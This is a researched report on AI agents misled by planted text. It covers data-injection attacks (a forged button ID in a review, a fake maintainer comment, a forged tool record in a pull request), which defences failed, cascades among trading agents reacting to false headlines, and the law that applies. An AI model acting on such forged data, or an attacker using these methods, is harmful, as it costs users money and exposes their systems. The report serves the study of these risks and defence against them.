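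Even a complete fix at Sentry would leave other channels open. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* (2026) points out that agents face the same risk from support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation. Tenet's later Ghostjacking attack was a variation that used security alerts. James Coker of Infosecurity Magazine reports Tenet's estimate that half of the Fortune 500 is vulnerable to it.

### Two mistakes a model can make about a stranger's text

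In July 2026, Choi and colleagues formally distinguished instruction injection from what they call agent data injection. They divide everything a model reads into three parts. The instructions, *I*, come from the developer and the user. The trusted data, *T*, come from the agent or its tools, such as the sender's address that a mail service attaches to an email. The untrusted data, *U*, are whatever an outsider can write, such as the body of the email.

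An attacker can only add text, *A*, to the untrusted part. In instruction injection, the model then behaves almost as if the text were part of its instructions:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In data injection, it behaves almost as if the text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

LLM stands for the large language model, and ≈ means that the two outputs are nearly the same. The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker does the same thing in both cases, but the model misreads the result differently in each.

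Khan's attack on the triage agent was an instruction injection by this definition, although Cline itself had inserted the title into the instructions. Agentjacking is harder to classify. Infosecurity Magazine compares it to prompt injection, and the false report does contain a command. But the developer had asked the agent to fix errors, and the agent seems to have mistaken a stranger's text for Sentry's advice on how to fix them. That mistake is closer to the second equation.

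Some deception fits neither equation. Choi and colleagues distinguish their attack from one in which job applicants hide invented experience in a CV. A screening model that accepts the invented experience as true has not misidentified its author. The false diagnoses of AIOpsDoom may have worked the same way, if the repair agents correctly traced the text to a visitor's request but still accepted it as true.

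### How a model misreads the separators

Escaping the quotation marks in a stranger's text does not reliably stop data injection, because a language model recognises a record by its general appearance. When Choi and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with false JSON records, the attack succeeded in 41.8 per cent of cases with escaped quotation marks. It succeeded in 38.8 per cent when they replaced the quotation marks with dollar signs, although no JSON program would accept such records.

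The overall structure of the false data mattered more than the exact characters. Complete false JSON records, with all the fields of a real one, succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of attempts. Loose false fields that did not form a record succeeded in only 11.8 to 20.0 per cent. An owner therefore cannot prevent the attack by blocking a few dangerous characters.

The models had to answer simple questions, such as who had written the first comment in a discussion, about 157 pieces of structured data. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's false answer. Without an attack, the models answered 81 to 85 per cent of the JSON questions correctly, so they could generally read the format.

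The models differed more on web pages. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini were wrong every time, Gemini 3 Flash 93.3 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, at 33.3 per cent each. An attacker doesn't need imitation punctuation here, because real web agents do not escape the marks they use to describe a page. When the researchers used imitations on GPT-5.2, its error rate fell to between 20.0 and 53.3 per cent.

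### A click, a maintainer and a review

Choi and colleagues used this method against commercial agents in three ways.

A web agent usually gives its model a short description of a page, in which each button and piece of text has a number. The model chooses a number, and the agent looks it up in a private list and clicks the corresponding element. An attacker writes a product review containing a fake entry in the same format, which describes a harmless button for reading more of the review but has the number of the real "buy" button. When a user asks the agent to summarise the reviews, the model chooses that number to read the rest, and the agent buys the product.

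The private list stays accurate, and the agent clicks exactly what the model chose. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Antigravity also identified elements by their screen positions, which the researchers could also forge.

In the false-maintainer attack, a user asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer suggested in a GitHub discussion. Specifying the maintainer is a sensible precaution because anyone can comment there, and the agents generally refused to run a command from a commenter with no role in the project. The attacker therefore writes a comment that contains an imitation of a second comment, complete with a maintainer's name and role. The agent mistakes the imitation for a real maintainer's comment and runs the command in it. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all made this mistake.

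The user's caution does not help here, and in a sense the attack depends on it, because a user who tells the agent whom to trust also tells it which forged detail to act on.

The false-review attack forges a record of the agent's own actions. Contributors to a project on GitHub propose changes through "pull requests", which consist of a written description and the changed code. A developer asks the agent to review a request and accept it if the code looks good. The agent first reads the description, where the attacker has imitated the agent's record of fetching the code and added harmless code that the fetch appears to have returned. The agent treats this as the proposed change, finds nothing wrong with it, and accepts the real change without reading it.

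This attack also worked on all three coding agents. It was harder to prepare because the format in which an agent records its actions is not public. The researchers had to extract the format from the models, using tricks that don't always work.

In further tests, ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender for an email, and Claude Code attributed a stranger's Slack message to the channel's administrator. Choi and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies before submitting their paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser had not replied.

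### Why most defences failed

The researchers tested defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. They added 108 data injections to the benchmark's existing 935 instruction injections. Every agent used GPT-5.2. The table shows how often the data injections succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | Successful data injections (%) |
|---|---|---|
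| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Searches incoming text for injected commands | 50.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | Has another model check that actions fit the user's request | 45.4 |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside data | 40.7 |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each field | 28.7 |
| CaMeL, no policy | Has one model read outside data and another choose actions | 25.0 |
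| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from and checks this before acting | 23.1 |
| Progent | Enforces rules about permitted actions and their details | 22.2 |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks the indirect influence of data on later choices | 0.0 |

The rate of instruction injection was 0.7 per cent or less with the added defences, but it was already 0.2 per cent without them, so the defences explain little of the low rate. The model had apparently learned to resist injection during training.

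That result doesn't show that instruction injection is a solved problem. The 935 attacks came from a public benchmark, and model makers may well have trained their models on similar ones. Khan wrote the title for one particular agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed it every time. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different, but an owner with a public issue tracker should probably worry more about attacks like Khan's than about those in the benchmark.

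Prompt Guard failed because it looks for suspicious instructions, while data injections contain only what look like ordinary records. It flagged about a third of the instruction injections and none of the data injections. The attack success rate was slightly higher with Prompt Guard than with no defense, but the difference was one attack out of 108.

AlignmentCheck failed because it checks whether the agent is doing what the user wanted, and after a data injection the agent still appears to be doing so, judging by the text. The user asked for the maintainer's fix, and the agent is applying what looks like the maintainer's fix. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. In 13 of those 14, its stated reason was unrelated to the forged data, so the human would have looked in the wrong place.

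Planning an agent's steps in advance stops an outsider from adding steps but not from supplying the details. If the plan is to read a discussion and apply the maintainer's fix, an attacker can supply the fix without changing the plan. The agent's owner could specify the details in advance too, but then the agent could hardly respond to what it read.

In CaMeL's simplest version, the model that chooses the actions never sees outside text. It receives only values, such as a sender's name, that a second model extracts from that text. A forged record can still mislead the second model, which then passes on a false value. The normal version should have caught some of these values by tracking their source, but a bug dropped that information when the second model extracted a value. Because of this bug, which the researchers reported to CaMeL's developers, the 23.1 per cent rate is a poor guide to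 what the design could do.

Progent blocked an attack when one of its rules covered the detail the attacker had forged, and the remaining attacks got through gaps in the rules. Writing rules for every detail of every tool would take a lot of work, and no one has yet found a practical way to have a model write them accurately.

Random field names work like the random identifiers that protected ChatGPT Atlas. An attacker who cannot predict the random code in a field name cannot forge a convincing field. In the simpler JSON tests, random field names reduced successful attacks to 3 per cent or less. They were less effective in AgentDojo because some tasks involve a whole list. If a user asks for the total of all transactions, an attacker can add a false one, and the agent may include it in the sum even though its code is wrong.

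The researchers also tried removing all the punctuation that an attacker might use. This stopped nearly every attack on JSON, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths. The models' accuracy on ordinary JSON questions fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent.

Only the strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed just 36.5 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent without a defence. Random field names and Progent kept the figure above 80 per cent. No defence in this test would have satisfied an owner who needed a useful agent and found a 22 per cent failure rate unacceptable.

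These figures come from one model in a simulated environment, and the attackers knew the format of the data. With only 108 attacks, small differences such as the one between Progent and CaMeL's normal version could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 50 per cent and 0.7 per cent is far too large for that.

### Approval based on the agent's mistake

Several of the agents asked the user for permission before acting. Claude in Chrome asked whether it could click on the shopping site but did not say which button or why. A user who had just asked for a summary of the reviews would have had no reason to refuse.

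The coding agents gave more information, which made the false-maintainer attack worse. Claude Code displayed the command with a note that the maintainer had suggested it. The agent had treated the attacker's false claim as true, and its note repeated that claim to the only person who could still have stopped the command.

In the false-review attack, the agent explained that the code looked good, and the message that followed was only a request for permission to accept the change. The developer could have caught the attack by reading the pull request's code on GitHub, but had asked the agent for a review to avoid doing that.

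## What happens when many agents act on the same signal?

A false headline can reach thousands of trading agents within seconds, whereas a planted comment on GitHub misleads only the agents whose owners ask about it. If the trading agents sell in response to the headline, the price falls, and the lower price is a new signal for every agent that watches prices.

### How a small fall becomes a large one

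Suppose a false report makes a few agents sell their shares in a company, and the price falls by 1 euro. Another 50 agents ignore the news but sell when the price drops. For each euro the price falls, they sell enough to lower it by a further 50 cents. The first fall therefore causes one of 50 cents, which causes one of 25 cents, and so on, for a total of 2 euros. If *d* is the first fall and *g* is the further fall that each euro causes, the total is:

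*d* / (1 − *g*)

With 90 such agents instead of 50, *g* is 0.9 and the total is 10 euros, five times as much. With 100 agents, *g* is 1, so each round of selling is as large as the one before. The price then keeps falling until the agents run out of shares or somebody else starts buying.

### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, posted a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that phishing attempts on AP's corporate network preceded the attack.

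The tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. New York time, according to KQED. Between 1:08 and 1:10, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 1 per cent, from 14,697.15 to 14,548.58 (Silverstein, 2013, *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking*). It had recovered by 1:13. The price of crude oil and the yield on US government bonds also dipped briefly (Associated Press, 2013).

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, put the fall in the value of the S&P 500 companies at 136 billion dollars. Most of that loss was only on paper. Investors who held their shares through those few minutes lost nothing, while those who sold near the bottom lost about 1 per cent to whoever bought.

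The hackers did not need to breach any trading firm, because the firms received the tweet from AP's hacked account in the same way as its other followers. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the tweet never appeared on AP's news wire, so a firm that compared the two channels would have had a reason to wait.

It is unclear how much of the selling was automatic. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena blame automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline, but in their other paper they acknowledge knowing of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved. Humans can also sell within two minutes, and some programs that never read the tweet may have sold because prices were falling.

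### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began without any false news. Staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their findings in September 2010. According to their summary, reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main share indices were already down more than 4 per cent on the day when they fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

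The regulators traced the crash to an investor selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, to protect existing holdings against falling prices. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The program used trading volume as its signal, presumably because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for 14 seconds of this. The high-frequency traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. All this trading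 counted as volume, so the 9 per cent rule allowed the program to sell faster.

The fall also spread from futures to shares as other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 3 per cent along with the futures.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-mini contracts trade, objected that the investor's orders were genuine hedging and made up less than 9 per cent of the volume while they were being filled. This is a fair defence of the investor, but it makes feedback between programs more important to the explanation, because such a small share of the selling is unlikely to have caused the crash alone. The regulators described programs amplifying one another's trades, not a planned attack, although US prosecutors later charged a trader over false orders placed that day.

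### Systemic traps

An attacker might cause such a spiral deliberately. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes six classes of content designed to manipulate AI agents. One class, "systemic traps", uses the combined behaviour of many agents to cause a failure. These traps are a particular concern because many agents use similar models and so are likely to react alike. The table lists the five kinds of systemic trap and the evidence the paper cites for each.

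| Trap | What the attacker does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | Sends many agents after the same limited resource at once | Game theory and experiments with simpler learning programs; the example of a market sell-off is hypothetical |
| Interdependence cascade | Plants information that agents amplify by reacting to one another | Analogy with the 2010 flash crash; an experiment in which a manipulated image spread from agent to agent |
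| Tacit collusion | Plants a public signal that helps competing pricing agents keep prices high | Research in which pricing programs learned to do this without an attacker |
| Compositional fragments | Splits a harmful text into innocent-looking pieces that agents reassemble | Experiments with hidden triggers in language models; the extension to groups of agents is conjecture |
| Sybil attack | Uses many fake identities to sway a group | Fake drivers that misled navigation apps; fake agents that pushed others towards a wrong answer |

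Franklin and colleagues call systemic traps "more theoretical" than some of the other classes. Sybil attacks have the most direct support, and Weckert's handcart of phones was a physical version of one. The scenario in which a fabricated financial report sets off a crash rests mainly on the comparison with 2010. The image experiment shows that a manipulation can spread among many agents, but it spread through their conversations and memories, not through a price.

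*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* discusses this class of trap and concludes that no single party can prevent such failures. In May 2026, *Agentic Trading*, a survey of trading agents, still found no studies of the combined effect of many agents on a market at scale. Researchers had mostly tested one agent at a time.

### False information and a single agent

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) replayed a month of prices for about 100 US-listed stocks to trading agents that each started with 5,000 dollars. One agent, which chose its own tools and steps, gained 11.59 per cent when it read real news but only 5.26 per cent when the researchers added coordinated fake stories, a difference of about 317 dollars. Without the extra news it gained 7.81 per cent, which was still more than it gained with the fake stories.

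Another agent, which followed a fixed procedure, gained 5.83 per cent under the same attack and never fell more than 1 per cent below its peak. On average, it kept only about 27 per cent of its money invested, so a false story could do less damage. One month is too short to say much about which design earns more.

Yan and colleagues also tested false prices by replacing the agent's price tool, which in practice would require a break-in. The replacement reported an invented crash followed by a recovery. The agent bought during the crash and sold everything the next day.

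The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* can only post text in public. The main agent used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. Fabricated information changed its decision in 62 per cent of trials, compared with 14 per cent for planted commands. Two short reports, one that the chief executive had been arrested and one that the finance chief had admitted inflating revenue, worked every time on every stock.

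In a small follow-up test, the attack failed when the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the false arrest report. The agent apparently relied on whether the report sounded like typical news. Adding up to 240 other headlines did not weaken the attack, though none of them contradicted the false claim.

Changing an agent's trades does not necessarily make it lose money. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks, with 10,000 dollars in each account. Repeated false bad news left the accounts 309 dollars worse off on average, while repeated false good news left them 1,309 dollars better off. The false good news led the agent to buy more shares, and their prices, which the attacker did not control, happened to rise.

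Losses can be larger. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which altering headlines on a single day reduced annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 in the worst case. In another experiment, a rival influenced the prices AI agents set by changing how market data was presented, without changing the numbers.

There is less evidence on shopping agents. Franklin and colleagues cite a study in which agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories. The result shows that irrelevant text can affect a purchase, but the stories made no false claims about the products.

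### Do agents make the same mistakes?

If agents' mistakes are unrelated, some agents buy when they should sell, others do the reverse, and the effects largely cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether this holds for language models. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and measured the part of each model's trading that the gap between the price and the share's true value did not explain. For *N* agents, the variance of the average of these unexplained parts is:

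(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Here *σ*² is the variance for one agent and *ρ* is the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. For the tested models, the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such agents would remove only about half of a single model's variance of 0.021.

More capable models behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, but seven models are too few to rule out an effect.

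Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the copies had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the share's true value. The researchers next gave every copy the same commentary, which falsely claimed the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When copies made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The commentary also told the copies to trade on the lower value, so the test combined false information with an instruction.

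*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examines how many agents it takes to cause a crash. Wang and Saxena gave three models a 300-share position and an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company. DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini-3.5-flash sold every time and GPT-5.6-luna sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always selling all or almost all the shares.

The models differed more when the researchers replayed the AP tweet with "the President" in place of Obama's name. DeepSeek sold in 99 per cent of cases and Gemini in 96 per cent, but Luna nearly always held its shares, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of cases. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax, and recognising that incident would not protect it from a new false report.

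The researchers used the measured responses to simulate a market. The false SEC report alone lowered the price by 0.1 per cent. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs. With 200 agents this happened in 92 per cent of runs, and with 300 it happened in all of them. The simulated share was thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash reliably.

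In these runs, the main cause was so many agents selling after the same headline. Feedback from prices was clearer in a test without false news, where a large seller pushed the price down by 9.2 per cent. DeepSeek agents that were already losing money tended to sell as the price fell, and 400 of them deepened the fall to 17.3 per cent. Luna agents did not react to price changes alone and made no difference to the fall.

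Agents can also pass mistakes to each other in conversation. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, false information changed 75 per cent of a single agent's decisions and 74 per cent of those that followed a debate among three AI analysts. The analysts tended to agree on the false story as they debated. When three analysts instead reported separately to another agent that combined their views, the rate fell to 9 per cent.

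### What can stop a cascade

Real markets may be sturdier than these simulations because their traders are more varied, exchanges can halt trading, and people can profit by buying what others have sold too cheaply. Prices recovered within minutes in both market cases, which partly fits this view.

In 2013, the Dow reached its low at about 1:10, two minutes before AP said the tweet was false. Some buyers had probably doubted the tweet, heard a denial elsewhere or decided that shares were cheap. But these differences among traders had not prevented the initial fall.

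The evidence from the 2010 crash is more mixed. Traders seeking a profit helped spread the fall in prices from futures to shares, and high-frequency traders resold much of what they bought. CME Group maintains that its automatic controls, including one that pauses trading, worked as designed. These controls may have limited the crash but did not prevent it.

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, using all three models instead of one hardly helped, and 200 agents still crashed the market in 92 per cent of runs. Giving the DeepSeek agents different investment styles reduced this to 4 per cent, but 400 agents still caused a crash every time. Varying how often the agents made decisions worked better. The market then crashed in 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents and 97 per cent with 600. Doubling the buying power of bargain hunters prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. The last three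 changes therefore raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but none of them made crashes impossible.

The researchers also tested the US rule that pauses trading in a large company's shares when the price stays 5 per cent away from its recent average for 15 seconds. The pause never took effect in 300 runs with the false headline. The agents' sales were spread over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

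Freezing the agents' own orders after a sudden drop was much more effective and limited the average fall to 1.1 per cent. But stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a loss reaches a set level, turned 400 of 450 simulated shocks into falls of more than half, because each wave of sales triggered the next.

A quick recovery does not reverse the trades made at low prices. In the simulated crashes with 400 DeepSeek agents, the agents sold 63 per cent of their owners' shares for at least 5 per cent less than they were worth. An attacker who had bet on a fall before posting the headline could keep the profit.

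Outside markets, there may be nobody with a reason to reverse what the agents did. If repair agents at hundreds of companies downgraded the same program because of the same false advice, nobody would make money by upgrading it again, the way bargain hunters can by buying underpriced shares.

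## Is it an offence when nothing was broken into, and who bears the loss?

Computer-crime statutes are poorly suited to attacks that manipulate signals, because they mostly punish entering a system without permission, and anyone may file an error report or post a price. Prosecutors have therefore often relied on fraud and market manipulation charges, with mixed results.

### What counts as permission

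The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorized access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The court held 6–3 that he had not violated the Act. People exceed their access when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, and a bad motive for using permitted access is not enough. The court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", and left open whether only technical barriers can put information off limits or whether a contract or policy can too.

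Most of the attackers in this report use access that the owner left open on purpose. But another part of the Act doesn't depend on access. It applies to anyone who knowingly transmits information or a command and so intentionally causes damage without authorization. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Someone who registers on a website under a name containing a malware signature, so that antivirus software deletes the customer database, seems to fit this description closely.

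In a recent trial, prosecutors accused a cybersecurity consultant of taking more than 53 million dollars from Uranium Finance, a blockchain exchange with a flaw in its code. According to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*, the defence argued that this had not damaged the exchange. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that the jury took about two hours to convict the consultant of fraud and money laundering. The case involved faulty code, not a false signal, so it is only a rough guide to attacks that use false signals.

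In the UK, section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts as well as unauthorised access. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant did an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knew it was unauthorised, and either intended to impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data or was reckless about doing so. An act is unauthorised if the person responsible for the computer has not consented to it.

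An attacker's purpose can matter more in the UK than it did in Van Buren's case. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent a former employer about five million emails. The trial judge dismissed the case because a mail server exists to receive email. The High Court disagreed, reasoning that the owner consents to emails sent to communicate, but not to a flood meant to disrupt the system. The same argument could apply to the thousands of failed requests an attacker might send to set off a repair agent.

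The High Court had also considered false data in *Zezev and Yarimaka* (2002), an extradition case. It held that making a computer record information as coming from one person when it came from another impairs the reliability of the computer's data. A fake Sentry report does much the same, because Sentry records it as an error from the customer's own application. The forged maintainer's comment on GitHub is a harder case because GitHub correctly records who posted it, and only the AI agent gets the author wrong.

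### Mango Markets

The best-known prosecution over a manipulated signal concerns Mango Markets, a lending and trading program on the Solana blockchain. On 11 October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg funded two accounts there with about 5 million dollars each. One account sold the other about 488 million perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no end date. Their value followed the price of MNGO, Mango's own thinly traded token, which was then about 4 cents. Each one-cent rise in that price would give the buying account a paper profit of 4.9 million dollars and the selling account an equal loss.

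Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied Mango's price oracle, and the price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango counted the buying account's paper profit as collateral and let Eisenberg borrow about 110 million dollars in other cryptocurrencies that its depositors had supplied. The selling account could not cover its losses, but Eisenberg had put only 5 million dollars in it and could abandon it.

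He later returned about 67 million dollars under a deal that Mango's token holders approved by vote. The deal included a promise not to pursue criminal charges, but that promise did not bind the US government, and the FBI arrested him that December.

At Eisenberg's trial in New York in April 2024, his lawyers called the scheme a "successful, legal trading strategy". According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*, they argued that Mango allowed the trades, so making them could not be a crime. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

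On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three of Eisenberg's convictions on two grounds. He set aside the two commodities convictions because of venue, meaning the place of trial. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found that prosecutors had not tied the offences closely enough to the New York district where they tried him. This did not clear him of manipulation, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the government could prosecute those charges again.

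The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had told Mango anything false. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* gives the reasoning. Mango had no terms of service and did not make borrowers promise to repay. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" the judge wrote, and it could as easily have been another word. Prosecutors had argued that by pressing the button, Eisenberg implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that the program measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had made no claim about it.

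That answer should worry owners of automatic systems. An applicant who overstates a house's value to a bank has lied to the bank. But if a program reads the value from a price oracle, the applicant never has to state it, and so can manipulate the price without lying to the program.

The defence that the program allowed the conduct has limits, however. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge considered Mango's design relevant to what happened on Mango, but not to the purchases that moved MNGO's price on other exchanges, which he judged by their effect on the wider market.

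### The appeal and the MEV brothers

Prosecutors have appealed against the wire fraud acquittal. In a filing on 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compared Mango's program to the software that banks use to approve loans, according to DL News. If the appeals court accepts that comparison, the case will matter well beyond blockchains.

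The appeal was apparently still undecided in November 2026. A new trial in New York on the commodities charges now looks less likely because the Supreme Court has taken a strict view of venue in another case. It ruled unanimously that prosecutors should have charged a man in Seattle, where he falsified an invoice, and not in California, where the falsification affected an investigation (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). Anello and Albert (2026), in *Has SCOTUS Scrapped Local Feds' Expansive View of Venue?*, think the decision probably leaves the venue rules for wire fraud intact, but different rules undid Eisenberg's commodities convictions. Prosecutors could presumably still try him in Puerto Rico.

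Another New York judge, Jessica Clarke, followed similar reasoning on 16 November 2026 when she acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. They had made about 25 million dollars in 12 seconds from trading bots on Ethereum (Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). The bots made money by trading around other people's pending transactions. The brothers used transactions of their own as bait, then exploited a flaw in the software that assembles blocks of transactions to replace those transactions after the bots had committed their money.

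Clarke found that none of this involved a material misrepresentation. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment" with no terms of use, and compared the case to Eisenberg's. She stressed that she was ruling only on the charges before her, not on whether the brothers had acted morally or committed some other crime.

Her decision is more final than Subramanian's. Eisenberg's jury had convicted him, so an appeals court can restore that verdict without a second trial. The brothers' jury deadlocked, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that the government can't appeal against an acquittal a judge enters after a deadlock.

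Both judges relied partly on the absence of terms. An owner could therefore strengthen a future prosecution by publishing terms that require borrowers to repay and forbid them to manipulate the prices the program reads. Such terms would do little to deter an anonymous attacker.

### Orders that a trader means to cancel

Some laws punish manipulation without requiring an explicit lie. The US offence of spoofing is placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. The order is real, since another trader could accept it, but it is meant to make others think that supply or demand is greater than it is.

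Navinder Sarao traded E-mini contracts from his parents' house in west London. On the day of the 2010 flash crash, his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to be filled. Other traders and their programs could see these orders and treat them as a sign that prices would fall. US prosecutors charged him in 2015, and he pleaded guilty the next year to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

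Congress made spoofing a specific offence in July 2010, two months after the crash, so the spoofing count had to concern later trading. But courts have also treated false orders as ordinary fraud. In *United States v. Chanu* (2022), an appeals court upheld the wire fraud convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because placing an order implies a willingness to trade. Subramanian, by contrast, declined to find any implied promise in the word "borrow", although the Deutsche Bank traders were using an exchange whose rules prohibited what they did.

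The table shows the main elements of the offences that do not depend on access, and how they might apply to a fake Sentry report and to the fake 80-euro listing that made a shop's agent cut its price.

| Offence | What a prosecutor must prove | False error report | False rival listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud | A scheme to get money or property through a false statement that would matter to the victim; intent to defraud; use of interstate or international electronic communications | Possible if the attacker wanted credentials or other property | Strong if the attacker never meant to sell at that price |
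| UK fraud by false representation | A dishonest statement that the defendant knew was, or might be, untrue or misleading; intent to gain or to cause a loss, in money or property | Possible, on similar facts | Strong, on similar facts |
| US commodity price manipulation | The ability to influence a price; an artificial price; that the defendant caused it and intended to | Does not apply | Doubtful, since most shop goods have no futures market |
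| US spoofing | An order on a regulated futures exchange that the trader intended, when placing it, to cancel before execution | Does not apply | Does not apply, although the deception is similar |

For the error report, a prosecutor might do better with computer-crime law. Sentry accepts reports from anyone with the public key, but the planted command runs on a developer's machine, which the attacker has no permission to use. The prosecutor could argue that the attacker gained access to that machine through the agent, as someone does by tricking a person into opening malware. The defence could reply that the agent had permission to run commands and chose to run this one. That reply would probably fail, since a deceived employee also has permission to open files, but courts have rarely had to consider it.

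The rival listing involves no comparable entry into a machine, since the agent read a public web page and the attacker then bought goods at the advertised price. Fraud is the natural charge because the listing offered something the attacker did not intend to sell. Only a program read the false offer, but the UK's Fraud Act 2006 also covers statements submitted to systems that respond without human intervention. The US wire fraud statute has no such provision, which is one reason the comparison with bank software in the Mango appeal is important.

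An attacker could make prosecution harder by being willing to sell one unit at 80 euros. The offer would then be true, and honouring it would cost little compared with the profit on 200 units. A prosecutor would have to argue that the listing was still misleading because its purpose was to trigger the shop's agent.

### When the attacker cannot pay

Many attackers are never identified, and even if one is convicted, the money may not be recovered. The organisation that authorised the agent then bears the loss, unless it can pass some of it to the agent's maker or the signal's supplier.

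The organisation usually cannot cancel a deal merely because software made it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault cut off the Quoine exchange's programs from outside price data, and automatic sales went through at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the sales, but Singapore's highest court ruled that it had no right to. Because the trading programs followed fixed rules, the judges looked at what the programmer on the other side knew when writing the code, and found that the programmer had not known of any such mistake. By that reasoning, a shop might cancel a sale to the person who posted the fake listing, but probably not sales to ordinary customers who bought at 80 euros the same day.

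An organisation cannot easily blame the agent either. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable, as the owner of a deceived agent would probably want to do.

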